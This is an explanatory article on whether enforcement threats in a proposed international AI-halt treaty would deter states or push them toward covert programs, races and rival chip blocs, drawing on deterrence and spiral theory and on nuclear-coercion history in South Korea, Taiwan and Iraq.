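# Do enforcement threats drive AI development into hiding or speed up races?

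## The question and two models that answer it

An enforcement threat is a stated or implied penalty for breaking a limit, such as sanctions, denial of technology, sabotage or military attack. Governments have used such threats against nuclear weapons programs for decades, and recent proposals to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems) rely on them too. The reasoning is that a state will not pursue a forbidden program if it expects to lose more from it than it gains. But a threatened government may instead build in secret, build faster before the limit takes effect, or join with others outside the agreement to make the chips it can no longer buy. Political scientists have long argued about the more general question of when threats restrain a rival and when they make it more dangerous.

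### Why a draft AI treaty contains threats

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In November 2025 it published the full text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would keep the halt in place until development can proceed safely, which might take decades. The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model. By the paper's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, already took about four times that. The treaty would also confine any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to monitored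 facilities. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 AI chip, and 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A halt like this gives its members little if others continue developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that a US–Chinese pact with no enforcement elsewhere would probably hold for a couple of years. Inspections help against secret violations but don't stop a state that breaks the rules openly, so the drafters rely on export controls and enforcement for that case.

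Enforcement under the draft starts with a member's complaint to the accused government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyber operations to sabotage AI development, seizure of chip clusters, and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. Members should treat them as a last resort, after trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, though that order doesn't apply in emergencies. The same measures can also be used against states that never signed.

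Many arms control agreements leave such threats unspoken. Scher and colleagues write theirs down because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement", and because a written rule can also restrain the states that use force. Whoever acts must publish the purpose of the action and the conditions for ending it, and must stop once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a coalition should also make its readiness to use force unmistakable, so that no government miscalculates and forces the coalition to follow through.

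The supplement also claims that a government that believed superintelligence would kill its own population would have no reason to cheat and would want to help police everyone else. Threats are meant for a leader who sees, say, a 95 percent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The hard case for any such treaty is therefore a government that thinks superintelligence is worth the risk, which is also the government most likely to look for a way around the penalty.

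Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the June 2025 air strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. They write that precedent shows states can take such measures but does not guarantee that the measures achieve their aim.

### Three ways a threat can backfire

The most obvious response to a threat is to hide. A state can't be punished for a program that nobody finds, so a threat against prohibited development gives it a reason to run a covert project, concealed from inspectors and rivals. Hiding a project makes it slower and smaller, a loss called the covert penalty. A state may accept the covert penalty if it is modest and discovery is unlikely. Even the suspicion of a covert project can undermine an agreement. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that a covert project succeeds despite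 the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

A threat can also cause a rush. Treaties take time to negotiate and longer to apply, and until an announced limit takes effect, a state can still legally buy chips and train models. Scher and colleagues recommend starting with transparency measures and building up to the full agreement in stages. They have good political reasons, since arms control has usually advanced in steps. But at each stage, states can see the next one coming, and the researchers themselves warn that the spread of AI hardware during a delay would make chips harder to track.

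The remaining danger is a rival bloc that builds its own supply. Under the draft, only members may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Denying these to outsiders puts pressure on them to join, but it also gives them a reason to make their own chips, because they learn that they can never again count on foreign ones. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition that includes both the United States and China to draw in nearly everyone else, and any remaining outsiders would have few other sources of chips or the machines that make them. A rival bloc is a much more serious worry if either country stays out. On a smaller scale, the same pressure produces displacement, in which a restricted activity moves to a country that allows it.

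### The deterrence model and the spiral model

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis set out two opposed models of how states respond to pressure. In the deterrence model, a rival expands because it expects no penalty, so firm threats restrain it. In the spiral model, a rival expands because it feels insecure, so threats make it expand more.

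The two models give opposite forecasts. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes based on Jervis's book, describes how conflict escalates in each. Under the deterrence model, the fatal error is a concession. The rival concludes that its threats worked and makes new demands. When the other side finally stands firm, the rival no longer believes the warnings and goes too far. Punishment is the fatal error under the spiral model, because the angry or frightened target widens its aims or becomes readier to use force. The punishing state then decides that its first penalty was too mild and adds another, and two governments with a minor quarrel can end up at war.

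The spiral arises from what scholars call the security dilemma. No world authority can enforce agreements between states, so each state arms to protect itself, and many of the steps that make it safer make its neighbors less safe. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, stresses that this can happen even when both governments would settle for mutual security. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, separates out spirals that involve no mistake, in which a state knows that its defensive measures threaten others and takes them anyway. In other spirals, according to the lecture notes, governments underrate how aggressive their own conduct looks, assume that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. They then mistake a frightened reaction for unprovoked malice.

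Jervis argues that a rival's behavior alone rarely shows which model fits, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. The North Korean attack on South Korea in 1950 looked to Western leaders like proof that Stalin would run high risks to expand. Jervis concludes from later evidence that Stalin approved the invasion only because he was convinced the United States would not resist, in which case a clear threat might have prevented the war. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on West Berlin, which looks offensive, but he wanted that leverage largely to keep West Germany non-nuclear and to prop up East Germany, which looks defensive. Khrushchev himself gave an example of threats producing a rival bloc when he complained in 1957 that Soviet pressure had driven Turkey and Iran into the arms of the Americans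 and the British.

The same ambiguity would arise with AI. Suppose a government moves its data centers underground after a coalition threatens to bomb prohibited ones. A government that wants to dominate its neighbors would do this to protect its program, but so would one that feared an attack whatever it did. Outsiders could tell the two apart only by how each reacted to a credible promise of safety, and testing that is risky because an aggressor would use the time to advance its program.

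According to the lecture notes, threats are safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because it is only probing to find out whether others have noticed. Concessions are more dangerous when the rival's demands are illegitimate, when the rival is strong, and when what it gains adds to its power to take more. Computing power clearly does this, since a state that wins an exemption to train larger models may gain a better tool for pursuing its other aims, including AI research. This is a reason to be firm about the limits themselves, but it does not settle how harsh the penalty should be or whom a coalition should threaten.

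Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that both models leave out an important kind of state, one that is insecure but also "greedy", meaning that it wants to expand for reasons other than its own security. Threatening such a state makes expansion less attractive but also deepens the state's fear. Glaser also notes that planning for a rival with mixed motives can lead to the same policies as planning under uncertainty about which model applies. A coalition that does not know a government's motives therefore does not have to pick a model before it acts, but it must consider the fear its threats cause as well as the restraint.

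### A spiral without mistakes

Much of the early writing on spirals blamed psychological bias. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) asked whether rational states could also fall into one. In his model, each state is either greedy or a security seeker, and does not know which kind it faces or how much the other side fears it. The states decide whether to build arms, draw conclusions from what they see, and may then attack. Whoever strikes first has an advantage.

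Kydd found that buildups rationally increase fear even when nobody is biased, because fearful security seekers and greedy states can behave alike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is greedy, and that half of all security seekers are frightened enough to arm. Greedy and frightened states build, and trusting ones do not. Once the observer sees a buildup, the chance that the rival is greedy rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.35), or about 46 percent. The observer now has more reason to arm, and its own buildup will have the same effect on the rival.

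States can also show benign intentions by holding back. In Kydd's model, the states most likely to do this are weak ones and those that arms races and war would hurt especially badly. Restraint must involve some sacrifice, or an aggressor would copy it, but not so much that a peaceful state would be unwilling to make it. This suggests that, under an AI agreement, opening a data center to inspectors could reassure other states in a way that a speech would not. Applying the model to AI is an inference, since Kydd modeled military buildups, not penalties for a forbidden program.

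Kydd also built a formal version of the opposing view. In the model in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, arms races start from a real conflict of interest, combined with doubt about whether one side can bear the strain of higher spending. That model supports hawks' old complaint that arms control is hardest to achieve when it is most needed. Both models are internally consistent, so we can't choose between them on mathematical grounds. Much depends on what each side can observe. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) finds that public misperceptions, which both sides can see, eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can keep the two sides in conflict. If that is right, inspection findings that all parties share are useful for more than catching cheats.

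### The choice a threatened state faces

Deterrence by denial convinces a state that the forbidden project will fail, for instance because others will destroy the data center or cut off the chips. Deterrence by punishment does not block the project but threatens the state with penalties for pursuing it, such as sanctions and visa bans. MIRI's draft contains both, and an air strike can serve as either.

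A small model shows how these threats bear on a government's decision. It is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are examples, not estimates. A state has three options, with these payoffs:

- Comply: C − qP
- Defy openly: (1 − s)V − P
- Hide: (1 − d)kV − dP

V is the value of the capability to the state, P is the penalty, and C is the benefit of complying, such as trade or access to permitted AI. If the state defies openly, enforcement destroys a share s of the capability. If it hides the project, it keeps a share k, but others detect the project before it succeeds with probability d. A state that is caught hiding loses the capability and also suffers P. A state that complies still suffers the penalty with probability q.

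Let V = 100, s = 0.5, k = 0.3 and C = 10 throughout.

| Penalty and conditions | Comply | Defy openly | Hide | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 20, d = 0.1, q = 0 | 10 | 30 | 25 | Defy openly |
| P = 60, d = 0.1, q = 0 | 10 | −10 | 21 | Hide |
| P = 60, d = 0.5, q = 0 | 10 | −10 | −15 | Comply |
| P = 60, d = 0.5, q = 0.5 | −20 | −10 | −15 | Defy openly |

At a penalty of 20, the state builds in the open. Tripling the penalty to 60 stops open defiance, but the state hides the program instead. With detection this poor, hiding is the best choice at every penalty between about 26 and 170. To get compliance through severity alone, a coalition would have to threaten a loss far larger than the whole value of the capability. Better detection can secure compliance with a much lower penalty. At a penalty of 60, compliance becomes the best choice once the state expects others to find a covert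 project a little more than 22 percent of the time.

Denial can also drive a program into hiding. If the penalty stays at 20 and the detection probability at 0.1, but enforcement destroys 80 percent of an open program instead of half, open defiance yields nothing, while hiding yields 25 and still beats compliance. Denial works better when it also limits hidden programs. If tight chip controls cut the share that a hidden project keeps from 0.3 to 0.15, then at a penalty of 60 hiding yields 7.5 and the state complies.

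The last row of the table concerns assurance, a credible promise not to punish states that comply. A harsher penalty makes hiding less attractive in proportion to d and compliance less attractive in proportion to q. In every row, hiding would be the better choice if there were no penalty. If q is at least as large as d, then no penalty, however severe, can make compliance better than hiding. A coalition that catches one covert project in ten must therefore keep the risk of punishing a compliant state below one in ten for a harsher penalty to help.

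The stop conditions and published statements in MIRI's draft lower q, but another provision raises it. Any single member may act on credible evidence that a state "imminently intends" to break the rules, and the Executive Council reviews the action but does not have to approve it first. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips stay in use under monitoring, and they acknowledge the concern that a defector could then move quickly, leaving others little time to respond. Short warning pushes governments to act on weaker evidence, which increases the danger to a state that has done nothing wrong.

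The deterrence and spiral models treat V differently. The deterrence model holds V fixed, so compliance depends on whether the penalty is large enough. In the spiral model, the threat itself raises V because a frightened government wants the capability more. In the third row of the table, where the state complies, a rise in V from 100 to a little over 140 is enough to make open defiance the best choice. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assumes that V falls instead, as leaders come to see superintelligence as suicide. They would then put V below zero, and the threat would hardly matter.

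The model covers a single decision under rules already in force, so it leaves out the rush to develop before the limit binds. During that period a state faces no penalty and no threat to its program, and if it moves quickly it keeps the full value. A rival bloc with its own chip supply would, over time, raise the share of the value that its members can keep in hiding.

The target acts on its own estimates of these quantities, which may be wrong. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, points out that deterrence can misfire when the two sides disagree about how much harm a threat would do or how likely it is to be carried out. Suppose inspectors would find half of all covert projects, but the target believes they would find one in ten. With a penalty of 60, the target expects a payoff of 21 from hiding, when the true expected payoff is −15. It therefore hides, and the threat fails to deter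 it even though the inspectors may well catch it. Intelligence agencies guard their methods, but a coalition that wants compliance has to reveal enough about them to convince a government that it would be caught.

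## South Korea and Taiwan under US pressure

In the 1970s and 1980s the United States made its allies South Korea and Taiwan give up work toward nuclear weapons. These are the standard examples of successful coercion. Washington could threaten both governments with losses they could hardly bear, and it knew a good deal about what their scientists were doing. Even so, South Korea refused US demands twice before giving in, and Taiwan resumed suspicious work more than once after promising to stop.

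### Park Chung-hee's bomb project

South Korea's ruler, Park Chung-hee, sought nuclear weapons because he doubted that the United States would keep defending his country. North Korean commandos had raided the presidential palace in 1968, and in 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from the South. *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr, 2017) recounts from declassified documents how Park then started a secret weapons effort called Project 890. The fall of South Vietnam in April 1975 probably strengthened his resolve.

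How long the project stayed hidden depends on when it began. The Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History* dates the start to 1972 and the American discovery to late 1974, which gives about two years of secrecy. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) draws on a June 1978 CIA report that supports a later start. According to the CIA, one physicist and one explosives technician had worked on a bomb design since 1972, but Park authorized a real design program only in December 1974. American officials already suspected him by then.

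US officials first became suspicious through conversations. In July 1974 the US embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior defense planners wanted the means to make nuclear weapons. A foreign ministry official had disclosed that the defense ministry and the Korean intelligence service opposed ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. President Park told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build a bomb by 1977.

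Firmer evidence came from South Korea's attempt to buy a reprocessing plant from France. A bomb program needs plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant to separate it from the rest of the spent fuel. South Korea could not build such a plant itself. By November 1974 a French diplomat had confirmed the talks, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). The National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) also credits a CIA officer, Richard Lawless, who noted in early 1975 that "something is clearly afoot".

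South Korean officials insisted that the plant was a small training laboratory. In October 1975 American diplomats told the South Korean ambassador that a year of uninterrupted operation could yield 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

### What Washington threatened

The Ford administration pressed the suppliers before it confronted Park. French officials said they would accept a cancellation if the company building the plant got its costs back. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, made NPT ratification a condition of the sale, and Seoul ratified in April 1975. Seoul also accepted that the United States could veto the reprocessing of fuel from American-supplied reactors. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* called this reading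 of the existing agreement "tortured".

The US ambassador, Richard Sneider, only then asked South Korea to cancel the French contract. He warned that the plant endangered an American loan for Kori-2, the country's second US-built power reactor. He also offered to support a shared regional reprocessing plant. South Korea refused on September 8, 1975, and again on October 23. Its officials asked why Washington objected to a small Korean plant when Japan was buying a much larger one from France. Sneider reported that this unequal treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

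Two senior State Department officials, Habib and Lord (1975), then explained to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Korean Reprocessing* why the threat was failing. Park's government seemed to think that the United States was bluffing and would eventually back down, and that it could buy reactors elsewhere. French firms had just been in Seoul to discuss selling two. Habib and Lord wanted to warn Seoul explicitly that it would lose $249 million in reactor credits. Their plan ruled out threats to the alliance and left existing contracts for reactor fuel alone. South Korea's two refusals were therefore responses to a fairly limited threat, mostly about money for one reactor.

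The pressure then grew. According to Hayes and Moon, American officials told Park's ministers and closest aides directly that the program endangered the alliance, and in early 1976 the US military delivered a threat to end support for South Korea's nuclear power program. Park dropped the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended all of Project 890 that December. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008) reports that South Korean foreign ministry papers, released by then, also attribute the decision of early 1976 to strong American opposition. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

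### How much the threats explain

Park had other reasons to stop besides fear of losing the alliance. Hayes and Moon describe "immense US pressure" in one place, but elsewhere they attribute his retreat primarily to demonstrations that the United States would defend him. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American soldiers at the border. Washington responded with warships, daily practice runs by B-52 bombers and a high alert for its troops, a larger show of force than Park had expected. The CIA also reported that Project 890 was going badly and that its warhead group of about fifty people had squabbled and made little progress. Park therefore gave up less by stopping than he would have if a bomb had been close.

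Some historians go further and treat the program as a bargaining chip. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* sets out their argument that Park was willing to end the program in return for concessions even before January 1976, and that he delayed the official decision while he bargained with the Ford administration. If they are right, American pressure affected the timing and the terms more than the outcome. The dispute is hard to settle because few South Korean records of Park's decisions survive.

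In July 1975, Lodal and Elliott warned Kissinger that even if Washington stopped the French deal, "the basic incentives for ROK [Republic of Korea] nuclear weapons development will remain". Later events supported this warning. In January 1977, President Carter ordered a plan to withdraw American nuclear weapons from South Korea. By May, South Koreans were openly discussing a nuclear option in speeches and newspapers, and in September the engineers of Project 890 resumed work on its missile.

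In 1978 the CIA looked for signs that South Korea had revived its bomb program and found no evidence of weapons design, uranium enrichment or reprocessing. It found researchers who wanted to keep the option open through work that Washington would tolerate. The bomb designers had moved to conventional high explosives, and South Korea had bought lasers that suggested the start of a small effort to enrich uranium. American pressure had therefore stopped the program, but some of the skills survived in work with other stated purposes. Interest revived after American protection weakened, not after a new threat, which fits the spiral model's claim that insecurity drives such programs.

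General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980, badly needed American recognition and closed most of what was left of the nuclear weapons program. Han (2020), in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*, dates the abolition of the weapons institutes to 1982.

Undeclared experiments continued in South Korea on a tiny scale. In 2000, scientists at the state nuclear research institute used lasers to enrich uranium without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. They produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10 percent on average and 77 percent at most. Weapons designers usually want about 90 percent, and the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms, more than 100,000 times what the scientists made. South Korea disclosed the work in August 2004, a few months after it had accepted broader inspections. It also admitted that scientists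 had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982. The government said the scientists had acted without its approval, but according to the Pulitzer Center, why they ran the experiments remains unclear.

The enrichment experiment stayed secret for about four years and the plutonium work for more than twenty, despite the many American soldiers and international inspectors in South Korea. The French plant had become known within months because it required a foreign seller, a contract and a large building.

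### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan's nuclear program began after China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. The CIA later directly linked the test to the founding of the military institute that housed the program, according to Thinking Taiwan's *Taiwan’s Nuclear History*. The earliest declassified sign that American officials knew of the effort dates from June 1966, some 22 years before the final shutdown.

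Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. In 1972 American intelligence judged that the reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year. The analysts believed that Taiwan meant to develop the ability to build and test a bomb, but doubted that it would take the final step, because it could lose American support if it tested one openly. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) traces what happened next through declassified cables.

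| Date | What US officials found | What Taiwan promised | What they found next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1973 | Talks with Belgian and French firms about a reprocessing plant | It had "definitely dropped" the idea | New signs of reprocessing work by mid-1976 |
| September 1976 | A secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology | No further "activities relating to reprocessing" | Contacts with a Dutch firm by January 1977 |
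| Early 1977 | Research better suited to bombs than to power, and an unmonitored exit from the reactor's fuel pond | Acceptance of sweeping US demands | Signs of secret uranium enrichment in 1978 |
| September 1978 | Suspicious work at the military institute | No enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production | A secret plutonium facility in the late 1980s |

In March 1977 the Carter administration told Taiwan to put all its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States, stop work on enrichment and heavy water, suspend the research reactor and send its plutonium to America. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave way in April. Taiwan closed a laboratory that could handle plutonium and shut down the reactor, but told most of the institute's staff that the shutdown was routine maintenance. The US ambassador, Leonard Unger, judged that the leadership had made an "honest, albeit reluctant"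 effort to comply.

Pressure seems to have moved Taiwan's work into smaller and less visible forms, from buying a whole plant to quiet contacts with suppliers and then to research at a military institute. The evidence for this last step is weak because censors have removed much of the 1978 record, and a State Department briefing from about that time found "no evidence" of a weapons program. It is also unclear who was responsible. American officials suspected that some scientists and officers wanted to continue regardless of what the premier had promised. The general who ran the military institute did not want American inspectors there and did not support his government's statements against nuclear weapons. Threatening a head of government works only to the extent that the leader controls the people in the laboratories.

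Taiwan's security was also worsening. Washington was preparing to recognize the government in Beijing, and at the start of 1979 it broke diplomatic relations with Taiwan and gave notice that it would end their defense treaty. That January a senior Taiwanese official told a defense symposium that Taiwan needed nuclear weapons and "need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the meeting objected strongly.

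### Chang Hsien-yi and the shutdown of 1988

The United States learned about the last phase from Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant. By his account in the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, the CIA contacted him in 1982 and gave him a polygraph test. He says he then met its officers every two or three months near a Taipei night market, mostly to discuss what Taiwan's government was buying for its weapons research.

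In January 1988 the CIA took Chang, his wife and their three children to the United States. Chiang Ching-kuo, by then president, died the same month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to cooperate, according to ABC 17 News. American officials visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded facility for handling highly radioactive material such as spent fuel. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there. Washington made Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and permanently shut down the research reactor. In March the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) relayed a report that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant. Taiwan still denied that it had ever planned to make nuclear weapons.

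If Chang's dates are right, the CIA had a source close to the center of the program for more than five years before the shutdown. Taiwan was hiding its work from IAEA inspectors, but the United States, the government most able to punish it, knew about it. An informant like Chang can reveal purchases and plans before there is a building to photograph. But acting on such information can expose the source, and the Americans confronted Taiwan only after Chang and his family had left. Secret informants therefore do little to deter a government in advance, because it doesn't know it has been found out.

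### Why dependence made the threats work

South Korea and Taiwan relied on the United States for their defense, much of their trade and their nuclear power. By 1978, according to the CIA report, South Korea had committed about $5 billion to reactors, largely financed by American loans. A US law passed that year let the president suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its safeguards commitments, which put Taiwan's supply of reactor fuel at risk. Chiang accepted American pressure because Taiwan had no other protector, though he complained in 1978 that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

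Dependence increased the penalty and also made compliance more valuable, since a government that gave up its program kept its alliance, its loans and its fuel. In the earlier payoff model, the state that hides at a penalty of 60 would comply if compliance were worth a little more than 21 to it instead of 10, even with the same penalty and chance of detection. Dependence also improved detection. Taiwan let in teams of American inspectors, and Chiang even offered to pay for American scientists to live and work there. Neither government had much reason to fear that Washington would attack it after it disarmed.

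However, a threat to end an alliance is most useful when the ally believes it and the United States doesn't have to carry it out. American protection was the main reason these governments could do without a bomb, so withdrawing it would have given them a stronger motive to build one. The CIA warned in August 1977 that a sharp break with Seoul could lead Park to restart his weapons program.

Several states that matter for AI depend on the United States in a similar way. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korea makes much of the specialized memory they need, and Japan and the Netherlands supply essential chipmaking equipment. All four rely on American military support. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy American chips for large data centers and also rely on American forces. If one of these governments started a forbidden AI project, Washington could threaten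 it much as it threatened Park. But the dependence is now mutual, because American AI companies need Taiwanese chips and Korean memory. Habib and Lord's point about reactors also applies to chips. American leverage shrinks when the target can buy from someone else, and China would be such a seller if it exported AI chips in large numbers.

Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, China has no American protection to lose. It also has its own nuclear arsenal, chip industry and leading AI companies. It still needs some foreign technology, so export controls and sanctions can hurt it. But the United States cannot demand entry to Chinese laboratories as it did in Taiwan, and Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt that a rival would leave them secure after they complied. The Taiwanese case may also be a poor guide to weaker states outside the American alliance system. In a commentary for the Carnegie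 Endowment, Burr (2007) called the campaign against Taiwan's program a success but saw little in it to suggest that Washington would quickly succeed with Iran.

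## Iraq, Libya and the lessons other states drew

Iraq and Libya had no American alliance to lose, and other governments tried to stop their weapons programs with talks, sanctions, cargo seizures and bombing. Both countries had abandoned nuclear weapons work years before foreign forces helped bring down their leaders, Saddam Hussein in 2003 and Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. North Korea has since cited their overthrow as proof that a government that disarms will not survive.

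### Israel's strike on Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, known as Osirak, for a site near Baghdad. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase the first real step toward an Arab atomic weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, Israel tried to stop the project by asking France to cancel the sale, leaking alarming stories to the press, setting off explosives in the French warehouse that held the reactor core, and assassinating scientists. On June 7, 1981, before the reactor started operating, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it.

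Osirak would have been a slow and conspicuous source of plutonium. Reiter collected estimates of its annual output in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005). Iraqi scientists expected about 2 kilograms, the CIA about 1 and the Israelis about 8, while even the most advanced miniature bomb needs about 5. Operators would have had to move highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times to divert enough for one weapon. French technicians worked there every day, and France could have cut off the fuel if they reported cheating. Declassified American documents strongly suggest that the European builders had already contained Iraq's nuclear ambitions, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

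Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, interviewed scientists from the Iraqi program after the 2003 invasion. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, she concludes that Iraq wanted its engineers to gain skills at Osirak that they would need if it later acquired a larger, uninspected reactor, and that it did not intend to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak itself. She calls the effort before the strike "directionless and disorganized". Hussein had jailed two of its senior scientists, and the war with Iran was draining the budget.

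The program looked very different after the strike.

| | Before June 1981 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 400 scientists | 7,000 scientists |
| Budget | $400 million | $10 billion |
| Route to bomb material | Plutonium from a French-built reactor | Enriched uranium, from centrifuges and electromagnetic separation |
| Outside observers | French technicians daily, IAEA inspectors every few weeks | None at the secret sites |

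The staff and budget figures come from Reiter, who does not date the later ones. The program had ten years to grow before the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it, so the strike may not explain the whole increase.

In September 1981 Hussein brought back one of the jailed physicists, Jafar Dhia Jafar, and told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israeli attacks. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the NPT so that inspectors would keep confirming that Osirak lay in ruins. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he argued. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to make facilities harder to destroy. They learned to disperse and disguise their plants, hide heat sources from reconnaissance, and build walls that would blow away in an explosion, leaving the structure standing for quick repair.

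### Whether the strike delayed a bomb

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) finds that Israel's 1981 strike on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program, but also forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite enormous waste, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later.

Defenders of the strike on Osirak argue that it forced Iraq onto a slower route to a bomb. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's version of this argument the best. Tamsett holds that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it could not master in time, and that this is why Hussein had no bomb during the Gulf War. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), CIA analysts also called the strike a significant setback, though they thought it had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

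Reiter replies that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 by either route, because its scientists had not yet solved problems that any bomb design involves, such as shaping the explosives that compress the core. He also thinks inspectors would have caught any serious attempt to take plutonium from Osirak. Nobody was inspecting the enrichment plants, and one former weapons inspector estimated that they would have produced enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

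The dispute is over what Iraq would have done if Osirak had survived. Hussein had told aides since 1978 that he needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, so he might have started a secret program anyway once he understood the reactor's limits. The strike would then have hastened that program but not been its only cause. Imad Khadduri, one of the Iraqi scientists, disagrees. He says in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program* that he was certain the earlier work was peaceful, and that the bombing made him and his colleagues angry enough to work on weapons. But Khadduri worked for Hussein, so he has an obvious reason to describe his early career this way, and Reiter considers the claim overstated.

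Hussein's new determination did not bring quick results either. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, reports that Hussein's scientists promised a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be, and by 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. The program began to make progress only after Hussein put his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, in charge. Kamil ignored a rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and other countries. If the strike had simply accelerated the program, the program should have achieved more after six years.

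The effect on secrecy is much clearer. After Israel destroyed a reactor that foreigners watched every day, Iraq replaced it with plants they didn't know about. The American-led coalition that bombed Iraq in 1991 knew so little about the enrichment program that it missed significant parts, which inspectors had to find and destroy. Air strikes may do better against a country that cannot rebuild, as in Syria, where Israel destroyed a reactor in 2007.

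Osirak also gives governments a reason to distrust inspection. Iraq had declared the reactor, and Israel bombed it anyway. MIRI's draft AI treaty would confine large chip clusters to declared sites, which would help inspectors but also reveal targets to a potential attacker. A government that doubts the coalition's promises may therefore want to leave some of its chips undeclared.

### Iraq's cheater's dilemma

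After the Gulf War, Iraq was under UN sanctions and had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Saddam Hussein promised to hand them over but tried to hide some from the inspectors. War on the Rocks recounts that when the inspectors caught his government lying, he decided to destroy the rest in secret. His officials did this in the summer of 1991 and, according to the site's *The Icarus Trap*, kept no documents that could prove it. The inspectors then had to work out what Iraq had once possessed, and could not tell which weapons had been destroyed and which were still hidden.

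Iraq's leaders faced what Braut-Hegghammer (2020) calls the "cheater's dilemma". Revealing more about their weapons programs made other governments less likely to lift the sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Every admission also proved that an earlier declaration had been false. After Kamil defected in 1995, Iraq disclosed far more about its past programs, including its biological weapons, but this only strengthened the belief of inspectors and American leaders that it had more to hide. Even a state that has disarmed therefore has reason to conceal old violations, because evidence of them can bring new penalties.

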